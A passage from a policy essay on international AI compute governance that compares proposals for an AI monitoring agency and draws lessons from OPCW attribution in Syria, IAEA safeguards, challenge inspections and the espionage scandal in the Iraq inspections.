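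Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits. *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model at the 10^24 limit would match today's 10^26 model in a little over four years. MIRI's authors would therefore also restrict research on better training methods and faster AI chips. The agency could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to detest such surveillance of scientists.

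The draft would give the agency most of the power to decide, as well as the job of monitoring, although the agency would not sell AI services or run models for its own benefit. It could pause an approved training run, order a country to gather its chips into fewer buildings, and control every sale of AI chips. Factories that it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In an emergency, its head could immediately tighten the compute limits for up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval.

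The agency could also demand copies of models that companies trained under its supervision, and it might rerun the companies' computations at its own facility to check their declarations. It would then have both the weights and the hardware to use them. The ban limits the danger, since these models would normally be smaller than today's largest ones, but the agency would still need outside inspection, which the draft does not provide.

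Governments would enforce the rules. The Executive Council could require a violator to surrender its AI hardware and could call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member state with credible evidence of a serious violation could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, even in a country outside the treaty. The state could act on its own intelligence without waiting for the agency's verdict, which is a surprising gap in a treaty with such an elaborate monitor.

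| Design | Who learns of the 10^26 FLOP run | Who can refuse it | Who enforces the rules | Who runs the model | Does the monitor stay out of decisions on use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' incident registry | The registry, if something goes wrong | Nobody, as far as the letter goes | Not settled | The company | Yes, apart from setting containment standards |
| Certification of countries | The national regulator | The national regulator | The regulator; other states, through trade | The company | Mostly; losing a certificate could trigger penalties automatically |
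| International AI Agency | The national regulator and, through its monitoring, the agency | The national regulator, once approval is compulsory | The regulator; states that export chips | The company, or later an allied partnership | Yes on paper, but the partnership would share its governments |
| Commission and joint laboratory | The monitoring body | Depends on the level of risk | Member states | The company or the laboratory | Only if the laboratory and monitor have separate funding and appointments |
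| International Superintelligence Agency | The agency, which monitors the chips | The treaty itself forbids it | Member states, if necessary by force | Nobody | No |

### Would governments agree?

American policy in 2026 gives these plans little support. The White House Accord is voluntary, and the US government interrupted even Britain's access to new models, so it would probably be more reluctant to admit inspectors from a body that included China. The EU is not pressing for a new agency either. Four days before the scientists published their letter, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, CNA reported.

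MIRI's authors accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk of extinction, a belief many governments do not share, and they propose reaching the full agreement in stages. Governments that were convinced would still have to agree on who votes. *An International Agreement* would start with an Executive Council of two, the United States and China, either of which could presumably block a decision. The draft treaty would have a council of 15 members with one vote each, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats but no veto. Moscow would have to accept those terms, although it refused to give up its veto over atomic energy in 1946.

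Another objection is that countries outside an agreement would race ahead. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, someone else might overtake them in a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that the agreement does not need every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter other countries' attempts to race ahead. That is plausible while so few firms make the chips, so the coalition has reason to act soon, before other countries build their own supply.

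Critics also fear that an agency with these powers would help authoritarian governments. MIRI acknowledges the danger but says that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence. This reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Readers who doubt that would be accepting surveillance of researchers to protect against a threat they consider speculative.

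The milder plans may also be slow. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model inspection rules. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so an AI agency that took as long would miss at least six generations. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of their organisation within six months of a summit, and suggested starting with a small group of countries if a wider agreement proved too hard. They also assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have their own regulators for it to certify. The United States still has no agency that licenses training runs, so Congress would have to create one before the American company could apply for a licence.

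## What should a monitor's mandate permit and forbid?

A mandate is the text that sets a monitor's tasks and their limits. A few words in it can turn a monitor into a regulator or leave it with nothing useful to report. Suppose several governments have agreed to create a monitor for AI compute but want to keep decisions about use for themselves. They would face at least one tempting alternative to each clause of the mandate.

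### What the monitor counts

The governments would first have to name what the monitor watches:

> The monitor shall account for the AI chips in registered data centres and for the training and inference that operators run on them.

They could instead write that the monitor "shall oversee advanced AI systems". It would then have to decide which systems are advanced, test them, and track them on phones and in weapons. Some of this may be impossible. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* warns of severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Even the narrower wording covers a lot, since ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* treats the scale of compute and how a system is used during inference as separate things to verify.

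The next clause sets the size at which an operator has to register:

> Operators shall register AI chips whose combined rated speed exceeds the threshold, counting together all chips under common control.

The draft applies the threshold to the total number of chips a company controls. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 chips and a company has 20 buildings with 900 chips each. The company would have to register all 18,000 chips, whereas a simpler rule that applied the threshold to each building would exempt them. The draft needs a definition of "control" that covers rented chips, because a customer could otherwise avoid registration by renting 900 from each of 20 suppliers.

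A low threshold would catch more evasion but also burden universities and small firms. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, judges interventions partly by whether they target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. That test favours starting with a high threshold and lowering it when there is evidence of danger below it.

### Keeping the threshold current

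> Each year the monitor shall propose a registration threshold, which takes effect after 90 days unless two thirds of member states object. Only member states may set a limit on use.

The threshold would fall behind the technology if governments had to approve each change by a vote, or even by amending the treaty, though they might prefer the control this would give them. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note that the chemical inspectors' protocols of 1997 largely still hold because chemical weapons have changed little. They estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

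Even the chemical convention's simplified procedure for updating its lists can take longer than that. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, member states agreed in November 2019 to add such agents to the list of the most dangerous chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, the rate assumed in MIRI's proposed agreement, a threshold left unchanged for 27 months ends up about twelve times too high for the ability it was meant to catch.

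The last sentence of the draft distinguishes two numbers that are easy to confuse: the registration threshold, which determines what the monitor can see, and a limit on use, which determines what operators may do. A monitor that could lower the limit on use would be deciding how people use AI.

### Which questions the monitor must answer

> For each registered site, the monitor shall determine whether the chips are where the operator declared them and whether the operator used them as declared.

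The alternative is to ask "whether the operator's activities are safe". Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspectors to have to consider whether a capability is dangerous, not only whether a substance is present, because AI chips have both harmless and harmful uses. A monitor would have to predict harm to answer that question, and any deciding body would find it difficult to ignore a verdict of "unsafe". The draft leaves that judgement to model testers and the deciding body. The weakness of this approach is that an operator could honestly declare a reckless project and receive a clean report.

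Governments could reduce this weakness by adding a duty to warn them about sudden changes, such as a tenfold increase in the compute an operator uses for its own research. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, describes warning as a weaker agreement than a cap on capability but a useful one, because development can continue and surprises do less harm. It also cautions that each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information, so even a duty to warn has to specify which changes count.

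### Who used chemical weapons in Syria?

A mandate may let a monitor establish that something happened but not say who did it. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, for example, could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons but was not allowed to say who.

The UN Security Council tried to fill the gap in August 2015 with *Resolution 2235*, which set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the individuals, groups or governments responsible "to the greatest extent feasible". The mechanism could name perpetrators only in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that the use of chemical weapons was at least likely. It held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the armed group Islamic State for two others.

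The mechanism had an initial one-year term, and the Council extended it twice in 2016, first briefly and then by a year. Russia vetoed a further extension on 24 October 2017. Two days later, the mechanism reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. The mechanism's mandate lapsed the following month. The fact-finders continued to confirm attacks, and Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* describes repeated Russian vetoes of attempts to restart investigations into who was behind them.

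Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW's own members and called a special session, the first requested by a member since 2002, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, records that the members defeated five amendments to the British draft and that Burundi offered a rival text. On 27 June 2018 the members adopted OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) by 82 votes to 24. The decision required the OPCW's Secretariat to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria in cases where the fact-finders had found likely use and the joint mechanism had not reported.

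Supporters considered this necessary. The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, argued that chemical weapons might become acceptable if their users escaped accountability, as CBW Magazine (2018) reported. A finding that sarin was used, without identifying who used it, also lets the guilty government blame its enemies. The Security Council could have identified the user, but one of Syria's allies had blocked it from doing so.

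Opponents called the decision to give the OPCW attribution powers overreach. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) argues that the convention gives no organ of the OPCW such powers, so members would first have to amend the treaty. It adds that only the Security Council may coerce states, and that attribution is part of that power. Russia also complained that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision, but that figure includes members that abstained or were absent. The convention requires two thirds of those present and voting, and the decision received 82 of 106 votes, or 77 per cent.

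In *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, Orakhelashvili (2020) makes the legal objection that a valid vote cannot give an organisation powers its treaty withholds. In Orakhelashvili's reading, verification concerns what weapons a state has and whether its declarations are true, whereas attribution concerns what the state did in a war. Naming a government as the user of a weapon also presumes it had an undeclared stock, which inspectors should have to establish first.

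The distinction between possession and use is less clear than this suggests, because the convention also forbids use and its Verification Annex provides for investigations of alleged use. The Annex requires investigators to report any information that might help identify where the weapons came from. The 2018 decision cites this requirement and uses similar wording in calling for information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. Russia's claim about coercion is also weak, because the Secretariat can name a perpetrator but cannot punish one. The objection about consent is stronger, because states that had agreed to occasional reports on the origin of a weapon had not clearly agreed to a standing team that accuses governments.

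Syria refused to admit the head of the new Investigation and Identification Team, according to Dawn's *New chemical weapons team starts work to find Syria culprits*. The team still reported in 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian forces had carried out attacks in March 2017. It was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports covering seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The most recent report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita, came more than nine years after the attack, based on dates in The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*.

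Physical evidence has since emerged to support the team's first report. After Bashar al-Assad fell, the new government said it had found 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah in 2017, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA's *بعثة سوريا لدى منظمة الحظر*. The new government has reasons to incriminate the old one, but the OPCW has independently confirmed that undeclared munitions were found.

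The wider mandate also caused political conflict. The convention's 2018 review conference ended without an agreed document, partly because of the dispute over attribution, according to Sanders-Zakre's *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (2018). Russia still rejected the mandate in October 2025, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

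On balance, the extension was justified, but its supporters had to win it during a war, against a government already under suspicion. An AI mandate could settle the question in advance. If someone rented chips in a registered data centre to run an AI agent that attacked a hospital, the victims would certainly ask who was responsible. The monitor would usually know who owned the chips, but it may not know who had rented them.

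The mandate should also say who can start an inquiry. Outside Syria, the 2018 decision lets the OPCW help identify who carried out a chemical attack only if the state where it took place asks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual patterns of compute trigger an inspection automatically, because states seldom demand one when the suspect has a powerful patron.

### What the monitor may publish

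> The monitor shall publish whether its evidence supports the operator's declaration, contradicts it, or is inconclusive. It shall name the operator responsible for a breach where it has reasonable grounds, but shall not recommend a penalty.

If the mandate said that the monitor "shall report in confidence to member states", governments could settle problems quietly and companies would worry less about their secrets. But a powerful member could suppress an unwelcome finding. The monitor can instead publish its conclusion and keep the evidence confidential. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, also combines publication with confidentiality. According to Fist and colleagues, developers would publish their safety frameworks but send summaries of the risks from internal use confidentially to the Commerce Department.

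Criminal courts need stronger proof than "reasonable grounds". *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (Abdulghany, 2026) argues that Syrian prosecutors should not charge any detainee with chemical weapons offences unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. A monitor of AI could therefore name companies and states and leave the guilt of individuals to courts. It would have to preserve its evidence for those courts, as the 2018 decision requires the OPCW to do for UN investigators.

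### Which jobs the monitor must refuse

> The monitor shall not develop, sell, promote or deploy AI, or collect intelligence for any government. It may run AI models only to test them or to carry out inspections.

A blanket rule that the monitor "shall not operate AI" would be easier to enforce, but it would also prevent the monitor from testing a model or using AI to search millions of chip records for anomalies.

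The ban on promotion is the most disputed part of the mandate, because the best-known inspectorate, the IAEA, promotes the technology it inspects. Its Statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Critics see a conflict of interest, and some of the Agency's decisions have been good examples. In November 2008 its Board agreed to help Syria study the feasibility and siting of a nuclear power station, while its inspectors were investigating whether a site Israel had bombed the year before was a secret Syrian reactor.

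Defenders see promotion as necessary to get countries to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspection. A country with no nuclear industry gains little from inspections, but it can benefit from a cancer clinic. Providing help also gives the Agency's Board something to withhold. In 2006 the Board declined to assist with the heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak, which could have produced plutonium.

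The defenders of the IAEA's dual role have the better case, because the agency earns no money from the reactors it promotes and its inspectors mostly check accounts of nuclear material rather than judge the merits of nuclear power. A compute monitor has less reason to promote the technology it monitors. The countries it needs first are those with the largest data centres, and they do not need help to obtain AI.

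Poorer countries would still want something in return for joining. The governments could add that "a separate fund, with its own director and budget, shall give members access to AI services". This would preserve the incentive to join without giving inspectors a programme to protect. Member states, not the monitor, should decide who loses access. If a finding automatically cut off AI services to a country's hospitals, inspectors would face great pressure to soften it.

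The ban on intelligence collection is meant to stop governments from using the monitor to spy. In the 1990s, American intelligence services used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and the inspectorate lost credibility when this became public. The monitor should still be allowed to receive intelligence from governments, because without it the monitor would have almost no way to find undeclared sites. But it should have to confirm any tip itself before it accuses anyone.

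Governments would continue to watch each other by satellite and other means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that protect such surveillance from interference and seven that prohibit concealment, all in agreements between two parties. They suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should also avoid obstructing this surveillance.

The monitor should not punish people either. *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It would have each country's agency maintain relationships with researchers close to restricted subjects and impose penalties on those who break the rules. The article also provides for a secure reporting system, but a researcher may hesitate to use it if the agency that receives the report can also impose fines.

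### Paying for the monitor and hiring its staff

> Member states shall pay for every task in this mandate through the regular budget, in proportion to the registered compute on their territory.

Governments often allow voluntary contributions for particular tasks instead. These can arrive sooner, and opponents of a task do not have to pay for it. The OPCW financed its attribution work partly this way. According to documents that Orakhelashvili cites, the work needed about €1.3 million in voluntary contributions in 2019, on top of money from the regular budget, which Russia said had grown by €4 million for the purpose. But donors choose which questions the monitor has the money to investigate, and an accused state can dismiss the findings as bought by its enemies.

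Charging members in proportion to their compute would be fair, but it would make the monitor depend heavily on the United States and China for money. Capping each member's share would reduce that dependence but raise what the other members pay.

> The monitor shall pay technical staff competitively. For one year after leaving, they may not work for an operator they have inspected.

The OPCW instead limits most staff to seven years. This brings in new people and keeps inspectors from becoming too comfortable, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it drives away expertise. They estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fifty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, a large part of what the OPCW spends on verification. The waiting period would make recruitment harder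 still, but without it an inspector might be lenient with a company in the hope of a job there.

> An outside panel shall audit the monitor every three years. The mandate continues unless two thirds of member states vote to end it.

The alternative is a mandate that "expires after five years unless members renew it". Expiry forces governments to consider whether the monitor is still useful, but it also makes the monitor easy to shut down. The Joint Investigative Mechanism needed a new decision to continue, so a single veto ended it. Replacing a lost monitor can also take a long time. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

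### Can the inspected answer back?

Inspectors make mistakes, and a mandate that gives them wide powers may give the people they inspect no way to correct those mistakes. A small team at the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, held on 19–21 June 2026 (AI Safety Tracker, *Global South AIS Hackathon*), looked for this imbalance in 128 arms control agreements. The team coded the agreements from a database that covers the period since 1817 (described in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*).

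The team scored each agreement on *access* (the authority to see and inspect), *burden* (the amount of reporting and compliance required), and *recourse* (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two parties had stronger inspection and heavier duties than multilateral ones, which offered more consultation. The team also published a report comparing the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

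This evidence is suggestive at most. Hackathon teams had 48 hours to write four to eight pages, according to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. One member's summary describes the pattern but gives no correlations, so the strength of the pattern is hard to judge.

Part of the result could also come from which agreements are in the database. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements have no oversight at all. These agreements would presumably score low on both access and burden, so the two would seem to rise together even if they were unrelated among agreements that have inspectors. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues count only 31 agreements with verified compliance, containing 99 separate mechanisms. Scores also depend on choices about what to count. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify* presents another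 index, built from the same database, in which users can change the weight of each feature.

In 58 of the 61 two-party mechanisms that Chennery and colleagues examined, the parties inspect each other. A state in that position has a remedy that may not appear in the text, because it can answer an unfair inspection with an equally awkward one. A country inspected by an international secretariat cannot do that. The hackathon's finding therefore matters most for a multilateral AI monitor, which would need to write its remedies down:

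1. The operator and its government see a draft finding and have 14 days to correct the facts. If they still disagree, the monitor publishes their reply with the finding.
2. Either of them can ask analysts who did not work on the case to repeat the analysis from the original data. The monitor pays, so that a poor country or a small company can afford to object.
3. A panel that neither the monitor nor the operator appoints settles disputes about what the rules mean.
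4. The monitor publishes corrections where it published the original finding and sends them to everyone who received it.

The monitor should be able to warn the deciding body at once, provided it marks the warning as provisional and passes on the operator's reply when it arrives. Inspections should continue during an appeal. If the governments delayed the effect of every finding until all appeals had ended, an operator could keep appealing while it completed the disputed work. A large training run can finish in under twelve days, before the first deadline for comments has passed.

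Operators will rarely contest a report that clears them, so the mandate should also let others, such as a neighbouring government or an employee with new evidence, request a second analysis. The monitor could refuse a request that offered nothing new, but it would have to explain its refusal in writing.

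## What must a monitor be allowed to see, and how are secrets protected?

A monitor can judge only what it can see, but governments and companies have good reasons to limit its access. An inspector who confirms that a factory makes no weapons may also learn how it makes its products. Arms control agreements deal with this conflict by setting different levels of access. The least intrusive is paperwork that the operator fills in itself, and the most intrusive is an inspection that a suspicious government can demand at a few hours' notice.

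### Paperwork, instruments and routine visits

Every inspection system starts with a *declaration*, an operator's formal statement of what it holds and does. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires a state to list all its nuclear material soon after joining and then report each month's changes within 30 days. A declaration reveals only what the state admits, but it commits the state to figures that inspectors can check later. If a state refuses to declare anything, the breach is obvious without an inspection.

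Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records what moved. The IAEA can install them only on terms the state has agreed to, and the state can remove them afterwards. In June 2022 Iran took down 27 cameras that it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the Agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had built since. Later inspections can rarely fill such a gap, although the gap does not prove cheating.

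Other sensors need nobody's permission, so they matter most when a state has refused all other monitoring. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres by the access they need. Some, such as a government's own satellites, need little or no access, while others depend on the suspected state's approval or on rules about hardware.

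On a *routine inspection*, inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself. They can read records, take measurements and collect samples, but only at agreed "strategic points" in a plant. They give 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. The agreement caps routine inspections at an average of 50 person-days a year for each reactor. A state may reject individual inspectors, but if it keeps doing so, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

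### What routine inspections missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted these terms. Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraq was also secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings on a routine visit, because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

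After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered the defeated Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors photographing lorries that were carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the following month.

The Agency already had a power that might have exposed the programme. Under the standard agreement, it can ask for a *special inspection* of further locations if a state's information is inadequate. It must first have a reason to suspect a particular place, and then it needs either the state's agreement or a decision by the Board that access is essential and urgent. In 1993 the Agency asked to see two sites in North Korea that it thought might hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, which increased suspicion but left the Agency unable to check what the sites contained. The Board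 reported the case to the Security Council.

A broader remedy, the Additional Protocol, took six years. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) devotes a whole volume to the preparations between 1991 and 1996. The IAEA's Board approved the model text in May 1997. The protocol's principal aim, according to the agency, is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

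A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more. It describes every building on a nuclear site and supplies a map. It also reports its uranium mines, the factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotor tubes, research that involves no nuclear material, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Analysts can check each item against satellite images or another country's export records. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the unvisited buildings at Tuwaitha or lie about them, and inspectors could have gone inside to check.

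The protocol also lets inspectors go to more places at shorter notice. They can enter any part of a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that the 24-hour rule also covers any other location the Agency specifies. There, inspectors may at first only collect environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface, which a laboratory can test for microscopic traces of enriched uranium.

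Governments kept some ability to refuse access. A state that says it cannot open an undeclared location must try to satisfy the Agency at a neighboring location or by other means. The Agency must give its reasons for requesting access in writing, and it normally lets the state explain a discrepancy before making the request. In a study for the Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department argues that inspectors need more authority than this once a state has broken the rules.

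### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper. Any member can request a *challenge inspection* of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.

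In return, the inspected state gets *managed access*. It may hide things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, provided that it tries to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the procedure:

1. The requesting state names the site and the breach it suspects. The suspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
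2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. When the inspectors reach the perimeter they watch the exits themselves, and they may examine departing vehicles but not people or private cars.
3. The two sides negotiate the boundary of the inspection. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the state's proposed boundary stands, but it must enclose the whole area named in the request.
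4. The inspectors present a plan, and the state proposes changes to protect its secrets. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, have the inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random, or admit a single inspector to a sensitive room.
5. The state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
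6. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the state agrees to more. The report has to assess how far the state cooperated, so a closed door goes on record even if nobody learns what was behind it.

At an undeclared site, the state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them in. With the 12 hours' notice, it has up to five days to clean up. That may not be enough to remove every chemical residue, but it is ample time to delete digital records. The permitted precautions would also suit AI badly, because they let the state cover its computers and log off from them, and the computers are what an inspector would need to see in a data centre.

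### Why no state has ever requested one

Since the convention took effect in 1997, governments have accused one another of breaking it, but none has requested a challenge inspection. The main reason is probably that the accuser takes most of the risk. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspect used its five days to hide the evidence, the suspect can claim to have proved its innocence, and the accuser looks malicious or badly informed. Naming the exact building may reveal how the accuser's spies learned of it. The suspect can also retaliate with a request of its own.

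Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government with doubts about another state's compliance can take the gentler step of asking the Executive Council to seek clarification from that state. The Council must forward the request within 24 hours.

Even Syria never faced a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, examined the option after the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people, and called it "uncharted territory". The OPCW was already sending fact-finders to Syria by other means, which made a challenge less necessary. Disuse also leads to more disuse, because the longer states go without using the procedure, the more serious an accusation the first request will seem. Masterson (2021) urged members to set a precedent partly for this reason.

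Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers at Uppsala, propose letting unusual patterns of compute trigger inspections, so that no one has to make an accusation first. Their monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, as well as any data companies volunteered. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other, so the network at least has some precedent.

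An automatic trigger spares governments the diplomatic damage of making an accusation, but they would then argue about what counts as an anomaly. If a monitor watched 1,000 data centres and each produced one false alarm a year, it would have to carry out 1,000 needless inspections, nearly five times as many as the OPCW plans for the whole chemical industry in 2026. An operator that knew the trigger could also stay just below it. It would be better to require the operator to explain an alarm within a day or two, and to send inspectors if the explanation is poor. A government could still refuse them entry, but it would be refusing an agreed procedure and could not dismiss the request as a rival's plot.

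### What an AI monitor would need from companies

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The IAEA compares three kinds of information, which are the state's own reports, its inspectors' findings, and other material such as news and trade data. A false report therefore has to match the other evidence to go unnoticed.

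Krawec discusses three of the tools at length. A database of public information is the easiest to copy. The IAEA's version gathers news, research papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. Researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers, for example on their use of compute, are harder to copy because they depend on the companies' goodwill. A complete, confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre is the hardest, because someone must have the authority to demand it.

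Ranking the tools by how much a compute monitor would learn from them would almost reverse this order. A newspaper can report that a company is building a data centre, but it is unlikely to notice when 300 chips are secretly removed. But Krawec rates the inventory low mainly because no agency exists to receive it, and governments that set up a monitor would remove that obstacle.

The monitor could then use the IAEA's basic calculation, which subtracts the amount inspectors find from the amount recorded in the books. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 2,000 and scraps 500. Its books should show 51,500. If inspectors count 51,200, the operator has to explain the missing 300. Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while a plant that processes powders and liquids always has some measurement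 error.

Counting them matters because governments do not yet have a better measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more ideal rule, under which an international body might approve a developer's argument that its system is safe. But the field understands AI safety too poorly for that, so the study uses limits on training compute as a proxy. To check such limits, a monitor would need different information from each kind of company:

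- **Chip makers** would report the serial number, buyer and destination of each AI chip. The monitor could compare these sales with what data centres declare.
- **Cloud providers** would report which customers rent large amounts of compute, and when. The monitor would not initially need to know what the customer was computing.
- **Data centres** would supply inventories, let inspectors count the chips, and share electricity records, which show roughly how hard the chips are working.
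- **Developers** would declare their large training runs and their internal deployment, and keep logs to support the figures.

### Three ways to examine a developer

A monitor that must also answer questions about models needs more from developers. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, distinguish several kinds of audit, each suited to different questions. In a *black-box* test, the evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and sees only its answers. *White-box* access lets the evaluator study how the model works inside, and *grey-box* access falls between the two. A governance audit mostly examines company documents, such as risk assessments and emergency plans.

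| Compliance question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Are the declared chips in the building? | Hardware inventories and a physical count |
| Did a training run stay below the limit? | Training logs and hardware records |
| Will the model help an ordinary customer to attack a computer network? | Querying the model |
| Does the model have dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use? | Grey- or white-box access |
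| Is the developer running the model it declared? | A comparison of the model's weights with the declared version |
| Did managers follow the company's safety policy before using the model internally? | Company records and interviews |

A monitor that only tracks chips and their use would seldom need access to the models themselves. If it collected model weights as a precaution, intelligence services would want to steal them. A monitor that does need access to models should have a written right to it, because voluntary access can be withdrawn. In 2026, for example, Washington briefly interrupted British testing.

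To work out who should do each kind of check, Stein and colleagues also compared audits in nine industries or settings, mostly American, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were severe or uncertain, the checks were intrusive and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did more where many routine checks were needed. On this reasoning, government staff or government-appointed experts should run the critical tests that need access to a model's internals, while private firms could audit documents and do simple black-box tests under public supervision.

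The public body would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU, and a test for a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors. Many would have to be specialists. Specialists make up more than 70 per cent of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices. The body would also need access to developers' buildings, security systems and models, though governments could limit this access to suspicious cases once they understood the risks better.

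Stein and colleagues call their staffing figures rough approximations, and they did not measure how well the nine regimes work. They based the figures on an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024, which has since grown a great deal. A compute monitor that did not inspect models might need fewer people, but it would still need engineers who could recognize a false log or inventory.

### How spying damaged the inspections in Iraq

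Inspectors with wide access are useful to spies. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq hid documents and equipment, so UNSCOM depended on governments for intelligence, instruments and many of its staff. From the mid-1990s it also intercepted Iraqi communications to learn how officials organised the concealment, and relied on American and other intelligence services to process the intercepts.

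In January 1999, American officials told reporters that spies had worked undercover in the inspection teams. Two months later, newspapers reported that American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system without telling the commission.

Iraq had accused the inspectors of espionage for years, and these reports partly confirmed the accusation. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them return. A year later, the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body whose staff were UN employees, not people on loan from governments. Its inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

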